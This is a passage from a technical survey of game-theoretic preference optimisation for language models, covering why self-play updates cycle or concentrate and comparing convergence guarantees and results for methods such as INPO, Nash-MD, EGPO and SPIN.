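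### The average policy

Although the policy itself never settles, its average over time does. Dividing the replicator equation by $\pi(y)$ and integrating up to time $T$ gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = T\left(P(y \succ \bar\pi_T) - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $\bar\pi_T$ is the average policy up to $T$. On a closed orbit no probability comes near zero, so the left-hand side stays bounded while $T$ grows. The win rate of every response against the average policy must therefore approach one half, which makes the average policy an equilibrium.

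In discrete time, a similar calculation gives an upper bound. The logarithm of $Z_t$ is at most $\eta/2 + \eta^2/8$, by a standard inequality for bounded quantities, and no probability can exceed one. Adding up $T$ rounds then yields

$$P(y \succ \bar\pi_T) \le \tfrac12 + \frac{\log(1/\pi_0(y))}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The middle term shrinks with more rounds, but the last one remains as long as the step size is fixed. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that decreasing the step size in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ removes it. For language models, the middle term can be the greater obstacle. A long text may have a starting probability as low as $e^{-200}$, and with $\eta = 0.1$ this term then falls below five percentage points only after 40,000 rounds.

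The average policy is also awkward to use, because averaging the models' weights doesn't average their probabilities. One would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each answer. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, add that convergence of the average justifies trusting a long trajectory as a whole, but not the policy at any particular time. These are reasons to use update rules with last-iterate convergence, whose latest policy approaches the equilibrium.

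With ordinary gradient training, even the time-averaged policy can fail to reach the equilibrium. A network computes its probabilities from scores called logits. Multiplicative weights raises the logit of response $y$ by $\eta\,(w(y) - 1/2)$, up to a constant shared by all responses, whereas the standard policy gradient raises it by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(w(y) - 1/2)$. Because of the extra factor $\pi(y)$, a response that has become rare recovers slowly, even when it would now beat the policy. In rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, Hennes and colleagues found that the time-averaged policy reached the equilibrium under the replicator equation, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, but not under the policy gradient.

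They saw the same weakness in an even simpler coin-matching game, in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. They measured regret, which is how much less the learner scored than it would have by playing the best single action in every round. When the learner also had a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. The learner saw the payoff of every action in every round, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

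### Partial updates of the reference and the opponent

Multiplicative weights replaces both the reference policy and the opponent in every round. Many training pipelines replace them only in part. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, describe these intermediate cases with two parameters between 0 and 1. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how far the reference follows the model, and $\lambda$ is the share of on-policy sampling:

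$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, $\pi_0$ is a fixed source of responses, and $\mu_t$ is the mixture that supplies the responses for comparison. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\eta\, P(y \,\succ\, \mu_t)}.$$

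It is the exact solution of one round of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses win rates instead of Bradley-Terry rewards. The step strength $\eta$ is again the reciprocal of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues write this strength as $\beta$, so their larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Setting $\alpha = \lambda = 1$ recovers multiplicative weights.

To find out when the policy cycles, take rock-paper-scissors with margin $a$, let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ be uniform, and start slightly off the equilibrium, at $1/3 + \delta$. The entries of $\delta$ add up to zero. To first order, the logarithm of the policy changes by $3\delta$ and the win rates change by $\lambda A\delta$, where $A$ is the preference matrix with one half subtracted from every entry. Turning the logarithms back into probabilities multiplies everything by a third, so the next deviation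 is

$$\delta' = \alpha\,\delta + \frac{\eta\lambda}{3}\,A\,\delta.$$

The matrix $A$ turns $\delta$ by a right angle and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{3}\,a$. The new deviation is therefore the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides $\alpha|\delta|$ and $\eta\lambda a|\delta|/\sqrt3$. By Pythagoras, it is longer than the old one exactly when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

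This is the instability condition that Chen and colleagues prove. When $\alpha = 1$, it holds for any on-policy share and any step strength above zero. When $\alpha < 1$, the policy can settle if the other quantities are small enough. They also prove a stricter condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy. It applies to every preference matrix, and in this example it reads $\alpha + \sqrt{3}\,a\eta\lambda/2 < 1$. For $a = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the two conditions give:

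| $\eta\lambda$ | $\alpha^2 + a^2\eta^2\lambda^2/3$ | Small deviation, per round | $\alpha + \sqrt3\,a\eta\lambda/2$ | Convergence from any start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.813 | shrinks by 9.8% | 0.987 | guaranteed |
| 2 | 0.863 | shrinks by 7.1% | 1.246 | not guaranteed |
| 4 | 1.023 | grows by 1.2% | 1.593 | ruled out |

At $\eta\lambda = 4$, the policy oscillates, and each cycle takes about 13 rounds near the equilibrium. It can't settle elsewhere, because the uniform policy is the only fixed point. The fixed part of the reference keeps the policy away from the boundary, since in the long run no log-ratio of two probabilities can move more than $\eta/(1-\alpha)$ from its value in the reference policy. Small deviations die out when $\eta\lambda$ is below about 3.8, but the theorem guarantees convergence from every starting point only up to about 0.58. Between these values, for example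 at $\eta\lambda = 2$, the theorem doesn't rule out a persistent oscillation from a distant start.

The condition for this guarantee is even stricter in larger games. Without further knowledge of the matrix, it requires $\alpha + \eta\lambda(K-1)/4 < 1$ for $K$ possible responses. With a thousand responses, $\eta\lambda$ would have to stay below about 0.004 even if the reference never moved. If each response ties with all but $d$ others, $d$ replaces $K - 1$, but this helps only when the judge rates most pairs as ties.

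Both parameters also affect where the policy settles, if it does. With full on-policy sampling, a fixed point of the update satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi)/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is the equilibrium of the penalised preference game with a penalty of $(1-\alpha)/\eta$. A fixed reference ($\alpha = 0$) is locally stable in the example only for penalties above 0.115. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit falls to about 0.026. A reference that follows the model slowly can therefore aim at an equilibrium closer to the unpenalised one, because it takes many small steps toward it. In the symmetric cycle all these equilibria are uniform, so the benefit appears only when the margins differ.

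Reducing $\lambda$ is a less attractive fix because the policy then learns partly to beat the fixed source. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preference matrices with a Condorcet winner that IPO fails to rank first. For each such matrix, some other distribution does make IPO rank the winner first. The distributions they construct favour better responses, which an improving model tends to sample more often anyway.

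DPO is more prone to oscillate than IPO. In the same game, it is unstable when $\alpha^2 + 16a^2\eta^2\lambda^2/3 \ge 1$, as if the step were four times as large. The factor of four comes from the Bradley-Terry curve, which has a slope of one quarter at even odds, so a small margin turns into a reward difference four times its size. With $a = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold for $\eta\lambda$ falls from about 3.8 for IPO to 0.94 for DPO. These results assume that each round reaches the exact optimum with unlimited data. A short round of training stops before the optimum, so its effective step is smaller.

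### Concentration under transitive preferences

When preferences are consistent, the same update concentrates instead of cycling. Chen and colleagues consider strongly transitive preferences, in which responses can be ranked and a response's advantage over an opponent never shrinks as the opponent's rank falls. Every Bradley-Terry judge has preferences of this kind.

Two responses are enough to show what happens. Suppose the judge prefers response 1 with probability $1/2 + a$. Its win rate is then higher than that of response 2 by exactly $a$, whatever the opponent does. The log-odds $L_t = \log(\pi_{t,1}/\pi_{t,2})$ follow

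$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + (1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta a.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds grow by $\eta a$ every round, without limit. With $\alpha < 1$, they settle at $L_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta a/(1-\alpha)$. If a judge prefers response 1 only 51% of the time, with $\eta = 10$ and an even reference policy, response 1's share settles at 52.5% with a fixed reference, 73% with $\alpha = 0.9$, and 99.995% with $\alpha = 0.99$. With $\alpha = 1$, the share passes 99% after 46 rounds and keeps rising.

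For any number of responses, Chen and colleagues prove that with $\alpha = 1$ the policy converges to the top response. Its entropy, a measure of variety that is zero when the policy always gives the same answer, eventually falls in every round and tends to zero. The policy collapses in the sense that it loses variety, but its accuracy by the judge's standard doesn't suffer. With $\alpha < 1$, some variety always remains. They give a lower bound on the top response's share that rises with $\eta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$, but the bound relies on comparisons with the fixed source, so it gives no information when all sampling is on-policy.

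The pressure to concentrate can grow as the policy improves. Suppose two good responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2 and 1, and thousands of poor ones have a reward of −4. Against a poor response, the two good ones win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, so these comparisons barely separate them. Against either good response, their win rates differ by 23 percentage points. Once the policy has learned to avoid the poor responses, the push from the second-best response toward the best is therefore about 55 times as strong as when it faced mostly poor ones. Chen and colleagues prove a general form of this for a single round, when there are a few good responses and many poor ones.

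They also argue that a more diverse reference policy can't fundamentally prevent concentration, because its influence fades from round to round. In the two-response formula, this influence fades only when $\alpha = 1$. For smaller $\alpha$, the reference log-odds remain in the limit at full strength, but a large $\eta a/(1-\alpha)$ overwhelms them.

Whether this concentration is a failure depends on the judge and the task. The update has converged to its target, the equilibrium of the unpenalised game. Concentrating on one response works better when the question has one correct answer and the judge is reliable than when the task is open-ended, such as writing a poem.

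### Simulations with human ratings

The proof of cycling covers one symmetric matrix with three responses. To test less regular matrices, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of human ratings. Each of its 35,331 responses has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers took 7,497 prompts and picked four responses to each at random. For every pair of responses, they drew one of the five attributes at random and set the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ to $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores on that attribute. Of the resulting matrices, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 were cyclic. They left out the rest.

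They then applied the update formula to each matrix for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy. On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations grew with $\alpha$ and with $\eta\lambda$, although the size varied widely between matrices at high settings. On the transitive matrices, the final entropy fell to nearly zero as either quantity increased. On two example matrices, they saw the same patterns when they replaced the true win probabilities with estimates from only five comparisons per pair.

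Simulations of DPO also oscillated more with larger $\eta$ or $\lambda$, while $\alpha$ made little difference to the average strength of the oscillations. Increasing $\lambda$ separately from $\eta$ slightly raised the final entropy on the transitive matrices. This result conflicts with the paper's main text, which lists on-policy sampling among the causes of concentration.

Chen and colleagues simulated policies, each consisting of four probabilities that the formula updates exactly, rather than training a language model. The simulations therefore apply the theory to more matrices but don't test whether real training follows the formula. The matrices also make cycles easy to produce because they compare each pair of responses on a new attribute. Response A can beat B on correctness, B can beat C on coherence, and C can beat A on verbosity. A person who judged every pair by helpfulness alone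 would never produce a cycle, so the 118 cyclic matrices can't be used to estimate how often human preferences form cycles.

### Looking for cycles in real training runs

We don't yet know whether training actual language models produces such cycles. They would be easy to miss, because the most natural check on progress, comparing each new policy with the previous one, can't reveal them. Each round of multiplicative weights picks the policy that does best against its predecessor, apart from the penalty, so every new policy beats the previous one more than half the time. In the table with $\eta = 10$, the round 6 policy beats the round 3 policy in 61% of comparisons and the round 9 policy beats the round 6 policy in 67%, but the round 3 policy beats the round 9 policy in 60%.

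A cycling model's win rate against one fixed baseline would rise and fall, but a model that had learned to exploit its judge could produce the same curve under an independent evaluator. A better test would be to save the model after every round and use the training judge to compare all the saved versions with one another. If a version beats its recent predecessors but loses to a much older one, the run has gone at least part of the way around a cycle.

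Even this test could fail if it averaged over prompts, because each prompt has its own preference matrix and the policies for different prompts may be at different points in their cycles. Chen and colleagues plotted individual runs of their noisy simulations because averaging runs that were out of step cancelled much of the oscillation. Most prompts may also have no cycle, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

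A full cycle takes 13 or 55 rounds in the examples above, so a run of three or four rounds would cover only a small part of it and look like steady movement in one direction. These models also omit an effect of using a single network to answer every prompt, which is that learning on one prompt changes the answers to others. This might damp the cycles or synchronise them.

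## Update rules designed to converge

Most remedies for cycling keep the exponential form of multiplicative weights and change the opponent, the reference policy or both. One round then reads

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta P(y \,\succ\, \nu_t)},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty for leaving the reference policy, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nu_t$ is the opponent. With $\beta = 0$ and the current policy as opponent, this is plain multiplicative weights, which spirals outward when preferences form a cycle.

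### Averaging over rounds

SPO (Swamy and colleagues, 2024) and SPPO (Wu and colleagues, 2024) keep the plain update and rely on the average policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) reports that these methods need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach an average policy with a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original, unpenalised game. In practice, developers use the latest policy, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

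SPPO turns the update into a regression that a network can learn. As Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, set it out, the method samples several responses per prompt from the current policy, estimates each one's win rate against the rest, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2\right].$$

Estimating the win rates of $K$ responses takes on the order of $K^2$ comparisons. Rosset and colleagues (2024) proposed Direct Nash Optimization, which fits these win rates by maximum likelihood. Its practical version uses the DPO loss instead, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) classify it as an online form of DPO in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. Tang and colleagues object that such a loss can widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses without making the preferred ones more probable.

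### A pull toward the reference

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) keeps the current policy as the opponent and sets $\beta$ above zero. It is therefore the partly updated reference of the last section, with $\alpha = 1 - \eta\beta$ and full on-policy sampling. In rock-paper-scissors with margin $a$, the instability condition becomes

$$\eta > \frac{2\beta}{\beta^2 + a^2/3}.$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.01$, small deviations die out for steps below about 1.5 and grow for larger ones.

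Zhang and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$ of the penalised game if the step shrinks as $2/(\beta(t+2))$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{32\,C^2}{\beta^2\,(T+1)}, \qquad C = \max(B\beta, 1).$$

The constant $B$ bounds how far the log-probability of any response moves from its value under the reference policy during training. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified that such a bound holds.

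INPO needs only a winner and a loser from each comparison. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is the square of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

A single verdict is a noisy measurement of the difference in win rates, and the noise averages out over many pairs. The minimiser is exactly the next policy in the update rule, provided both responses come from the current policy.

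Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, also changes the opponent. Instead of playing its current self, the policy plays a geometric mixture of itself and the reference,

$$\nu_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}.$$

This opponent lies closer to the reference, so the policy's latest change has less effect on the next update. With the same decreasing step sizes, the distance to the penalised equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$, and the proof does not require a bound on log-probabilities. With a fixed step size, however, the policy generally settles away from that equilibrium, because a fixed point of the update satisfies $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{P(y \succ \nu)/\beta}$ and is therefore a best response to the mixture $\nu$ rather than to $\pi$. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD's error accordingly fell at a steady rate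 and then levelled off above zero.

### One look-ahead step

In each update, Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) first computes a tentative next policy $\pi_{t+1/2}$ by playing against the current policy $\pi_t$. It then returns to $\pi_t$ and takes the actual step with $\pi_{t+1/2}$ as the opponent.

The same rock-paper-scissors game (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1) shows the effect with $a = 0.2$, no penalty and $\eta = 3$, starting from 50%, 25% and 25%. Against the starting policy, the three responses win 50%, 45% and 55% of the time. The plain update therefore moves probability from response 2 to response 3 and leaves response 1, the overused one, almost unchanged. Against the tentative policy, response 1 wins only 48.5% of the time, because that policy gives response 3 more probability than response 2. The actual step therefore reduces the probability of response 1.

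| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0313 |
| After a plain step | 49.7% | 21.4% | 28.9% | 0.0307 |
| After a look-ahead step | 48.0% | 22.2% | 29.8% | 0.0317 |
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0370 |

A higher product means a smaller KL distance from the equilibrium. The plain step increases the distance and the look-ahead step reduces it.

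The same happens from any point near the equilibrium. A plain step adds to the deviation $\delta$ a copy of itself, turned by a right angle and scaled by $k = \eta a/\sqrt3$. Writing $J$ for the quarter turn, the tentative deviation is $\delta + kJ\delta$. The actual step applies the turn to that:

$$\delta' = \delta + kJ(\delta + kJ\delta) = (1-k^2)\,\delta + kJ\delta,$$

since two quarter turns reverse the direction. The term $-k^2\delta$ points back at the equilibrium. The deviation's length changes by a factor of $\sqrt{1-k^2+k^4}$, which is below one whenever $k$ is between 0 and 1, whereas the plain step's factor is $\sqrt{1+k^2}$. With $a = 0.2$ and $\eta = 1$, the deviation shrinks by 30% per lap instead of growing by 44%.

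Optimistic mirror descent gets a similar effect without a second round of sampling. It predicts the next win rates by extending the trend of the last two rounds:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\,[\,2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\,]}.$$

For small steps near the equilibrium, the optimistic update damps the rotation about as much as the look-ahead does. Munos and colleagues cite earlier work that proves last-iterate convergence for an optimistic form of multiplicative weights. For ONPO, a 2025 language-model method in this family, Zhou and colleagues list a guarantee only for the average policy, after about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

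EGPO's own guarantee covers the latest policy. For $n$ possible responses and a step of at most $1/(\beta + 2n + 1)$, Zhou and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le (1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_0) + \frac{4\sigma^2\log(3n)}{\beta},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the estimated win rates. This is linear convergence, meaning that the bound shrinks by a constant fraction each round until it reaches a floor set by the noise. With exact win rates, a uniform reference and $\beta = \varepsilon/(4\log n)$, the latest policy also gets within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in the original game after about $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ rounds. Zhou and colleagues summarise this as $1/\varepsilon$, but the permitted step shrinks as the number of responses grows, so the number of rounds rises in proportion to $n$.

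### Proximal steps and reference resets

The look-ahead approximates an ideal update in which the opponent is the next policy itself. A proximal-point method aims at this ideal directly. Each outer step adds a second penalty $\gamma$ for leaving the previous policy and solves the resulting game:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \left(\pi_k(y)^{\gamma}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\, e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi_{k+1})}\right)^{1/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

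This is the common formula with $\eta = 1/(\beta+\gamma)$ and $\nu = \pi_{k+1}$. The new policy appears on both sides, so each step requires an inner loop of training, but the method damps rotation at any step size. For rock-paper-scissors with $a = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a uniform reference, a small deviation changes as follows in each round.

| Opponent | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 3$ | $\eta = 10$ |
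|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (INPO) | shrinks by 0.3% | grows by 3.0% | grows by 46% |
| Mixture with the reference (Nash-MD) | shrinks by 0.3% | grows by 2.7% | grows by 37% |
| Tentative next policy (EGPO) | shrinks by 1.7% | shrinks by 8.6% | grows by 13% |
| Next policy itself (proximal point) | shrinks by 1.7% | shrinks by 8.3% | shrinks by 41% |

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues developed this scheme in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) because the usual theory assumes training can set a policy's probabilities independently, while a network's probabilities share parameters. They first studied plain self-play with policy gradients, which they show is equivalent to an online version of IPO. Its latest policy converges if $\beta m \ge G^2$, where $G$ limits how much the policy can change per unit change in the parameters, and $m$ measures how steep the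 training objective is when the policy is far from optimal. They leave open whether this condition is necessary for convergence or only for their proof.

The extra penalty lets each inner game meet the condition, whatever the original $\beta$. If the inner loops are accurate, the distance to the penalised equilibrium falls by a factor of $1 + \beta/(2\gamma)$ per outer step, down to a floor that depends on the inner error. A large $\gamma$ makes the inner games easier but slows the outer progress. For a single prompt with independently adjustable probabilities, the procedure needs about $1/\varepsilon$ updates and $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For suitably regular networks across many prompts, the general bounds are $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates and $1/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous policy $\pi_k$ with a running average of the network's recent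 weights.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) uses the same idea to reach the equilibrium of the original game. It solves a penalised game, makes that game's equilibrium the new reference, and repeats. Within each game, it uses the INPO update with a rescaled step, which converges linearly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that each new equilibrium is closer to the original game's equilibrium than the previous one, but they give no convergence rate for this outer sequence. In rock-paper-scissors with $a = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each reset of the reference to the penalised game's exact equilibrium shrinks a small deviation from the original game's equilibrium by 35%.

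The version that Wang and colleagues run on language models differs from the theorem by holding both the opponent and the reference fixed during the inner loop and replacing them together at the end. The inner loop therefore finds a best response to an old policy, not an equilibrium. With exact updates of independent probabilities, the loop produces a multiplicative-weights step of size at most $1/\beta$, however long it runs. On the same example, a completed loop increases the deviation by 53%.

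RSPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, adds a penalty for distance from the reference policy to the SPPO loss. With the ordinary KL penalty, its idealised update has the same form as INPO's. RSPO also allows other measures of distance, such as the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's.

### The guarantees compared

| Method | What converges | Game | Rate | Main assumptions |
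|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Average policy | Original | About $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds | Exact win rates |
| ONPO | Average policy | Original | About $1/\varepsilon$ rounds | Exact win rates |
| INPO | Latest policy | Penalised | Distance falls as $1/T$ | Shrinking steps; bounded log-probability ratios |
| Nash-MD | Latest policy | Penalised | Distance falls as $1/T$ | Shrinking steps; exact mixture |
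| RSPO | Latest policy | Penalised | None stated | Small steps; a sufficiently convex penalty |
| MPO | Latest policy | Penalised, then original | Linear within each game; none for the original | Nearly solved games before each reset |
| EGPO | Latest policy | Penalised | Linear, down to a noise floor | Steps below $1/(2n)$ |
| EGPO | Latest policy | Original | About $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ rounds | As above, with exact win rates and a uniform reference |
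| Proximal point | Latest policy | Penalised | Linear in outer steps, down to an error floor | Accurate inner loops; regular parameterisation |

INPO also has a guarantee for its average policy, whose duality gap in the penalised game falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

### Results with language models

Researchers have tried all of these methods on language models, though mostly small ones. The evaluators in the table are also models. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answer over its own, with a correction for answer length.

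| Method | Policy | Judge in training | Training length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | LLaMA-3-8B | 8B preference model | 3 rounds | 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0; SPPO 32.8%, iterative DPO 28.5% |
| MPO | Gemma-2B | 2B preference model | 3 rounds | 79.5% wins and 9.6% losses against the starting model, judged by GPT-4o |
| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | 2B preference model | 10 epochs | 77.4% against the reference and 53–56% against Nash-MD, by the training judge |
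| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | 2B preference model | Not stated in rounds | 53.4% against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO, judged by Gemma-3-27B |
| RSPO | Mistral-7B | 0.4B preference model | 3 rounds | 35.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0; SPPO 28.5% |

The INPO and MPO results date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, as are the Nash-MD experiments on summarising texts. Munos and colleagues varied the starting model's share in the opponent from 0, which is plain self-play, to 1, which is training only against the starting model. The evaluator, PaLM 2 Large, preferred the policy trained with a share of 0.125 to the self-play policy 59% of the time, and to the policy trained only against the starting model 84% of the time. They present the experiments as an illustration of the method, so they used one group of settings for all the game-based algorithms and did not try to optimise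 them. Proving the method superior would take a larger evaluation, and a fair comparison with reward-based training would also have to account for the quality of the two judges.

These comparisons reveal little about cycling. INPO shows this most clearly, because Zhang and colleagues also trained it with a Bradley-Terry reward model as the judge. With that judge, INPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and iterative DPO scored 28.3%. Better handling of intransitive preferences can't explain this lead, since a Bradley-Terry model can't produce a cycle. With the preference model as the judge, INPO's lead grew from about 9 to 14 points. Intransitive preferences might explain some of that increase, but Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that preference models are more accurate than reward models.

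Removing the KL penalty from INPO, which also removes its guarantee of last-iterate convergence, lowered the score only from 42.6% to 41.6%. Three rounds may be too few for an outward spiral to matter. The proof also assumes ordinary samples from the policy, whereas the researchers trained on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, selected by a knockout tournament.

Zhou and colleagues describe their trained judge as non-transitive because MPO does worse than Nash-MD against the reference but wins 51% to 54% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. This shows only that the judge's win rates against one baseline rank the two methods differently than a direct comparison does. It isn't a cycle, since both methods also beat the reference. EGPO also beats MPO narrowly, in 51% to 53% of comparisons. For each algorithm, they compared the two checkpoints that did best against the reference.

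Experiments by Tiapkin and colleagues show that a method can perform very differently on a constructed game and on language. They trained small networks on a game with randomly drawn, intransitive preferences. Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium, EGPO's two steps were not enough to stabilise training, and online DPO diverged. But on language prompts, online DPO beat online IPO, winning 52.8% of comparisons with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The cause of the divergence either did not arise in the language run or did not affect the evaluator's judgments. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the language comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take about a thousand GPU-hours.

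### Many rounds, many responses and a fallible judge

The bounds guarantee convergence only after far more rounds than iterative training uses. With $\beta = 0.1$, Nash-MD's theorem guarantees a KL distance of 0.1 only after about 8,000 rounds. EGPO has a linear rate, but with a thousand possible responses and the same $\beta$, even the largest permitted step size takes about 46,000 rounds to reduce the first term of its bound tenfold. These are worst-case figures, and real runs may converge much sooner. In EGPO and Nash Prox, a round is a single gradient step, so one training run contains many rounds. But for methods that collect a new dataset each round, the theorems give no useful guarantee for a run of three rounds.

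Sampling is another difficulty. The loss that makes EGPO's gradient steps match its theory requires responses drawn uniformly from all possible ones, almost all of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at a high temperature, choosing only among the ten most likely tokens at each position. Implementations of Nash-MD also rely on an approximation, because the exact mixture of two policies over whole responses takes too much computation.

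Even exact convergence would only reach the equilibrium of the judge's preferences. Tang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SPPO for up nine rounds using a weak judge, the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 score peaked at 29.2% in the third round. They attribute the later decline to over-optimisation, meaning that the policy had moved to responses that the judge scores inaccurately. They did not use PairRM to compare the saved versions of the model with one another, so the decline alone doesn't rule out cycling. With the KL penalty, the score rose from 25.5% to 34.2% over three rounds, and the responses became more varied.

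Tang and colleagues got their best result, 35.4%, by combining the KL penalty with a forward KL penalty. The convergence theorem doesn't clearly cover this combination, because they found that strengthening the forward KL penalty lowered win rates and attribute this to its violation of a convexity assumption. Penalties improved results by about 5 points for LLaMA-8B but only 1.3 for a Gemma model.

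Such results complicate the case for aiming at the original game. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty distorts the preferences that training is supposed to satisfy, and in their ablation, resetting the reference did better than keeping it fixed. But Tang and colleagues found that staying close to a fixed reference improved the outcome. Both findings could hold if a penalty mostly holds a policy back when the judge is reliable and mostly protects it when the judge is unreliable. The experiments can't confirm this explanation because they used different models, judges, prompts and penalty strengths.

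The theorems also assume that the preference matrix stays the same in every round. If new labels or a retrained judge change it, the equilibrium moves. When the equilibrium moves by $d$ per round and the update rule removes a fraction $c$ of the remaining distance per round, the policy can lag behind by as much as $d/c$. In the rock-paper-scissors example with $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, if the equilibrium moves by 0.01 percentage points per round, INPO could lag by up to 3 points and EGPO by up to 0.6.

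## Self-play against human demonstrations

The methods described so far all need a judge to compare responses. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) needs only a set of prompts with good answers, called demonstrations, because it counts the demonstration as the winner of every comparison. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make the demonstrations more probable. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed SPIN for models that have already had this training and gain little from repeating it.

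### One round of SPIN

The current model $\pi_t$ generates a response $y'$ to every prompt. A new model $\pi$, which begins as a copy of $\pi_t$, then learns to distinguish these responses from the demonstrations $y$. At the end of the round, $\pi$ becomes the next opponent and generates the next set of responses.

The new model tells responses apart by means of its own probabilities. Each response gets the score

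$$f(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)},$$

which is high if the new model makes the response more probable than the old one did. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\; y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\ell\big(f(y) - f(y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(u) = \log(1+e^{-u}),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response and the previous model as the reference policy.

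Chen and colleagues derive the score from a game with two moves. One player picks the function $f$ that best separates demonstrations from the old model's responses. The other picks a policy that scores high on $f$, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. The exact solution to this second move is proportional to $\pi_t e^{f/\beta}$. If $f$ has the form above, that solution is the new model, so both moves can be done in one training run.

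### Why the loop stops at the demonstrations

Take two responses $a$ and $b$. Training meets them with $a$ as the demonstration at a rate of $p(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and with $b$ as the demonstration at a rate of $p(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of these rates:

$$f(a) - f(b) = \log\frac{p(a)\,\pi_t(b)}{p(b)\,\pi_t(a)}.$$

The best score is therefore $\log(p/\pi_t)$ plus a constant. Putting this into the definition of $f$ gives the next model,

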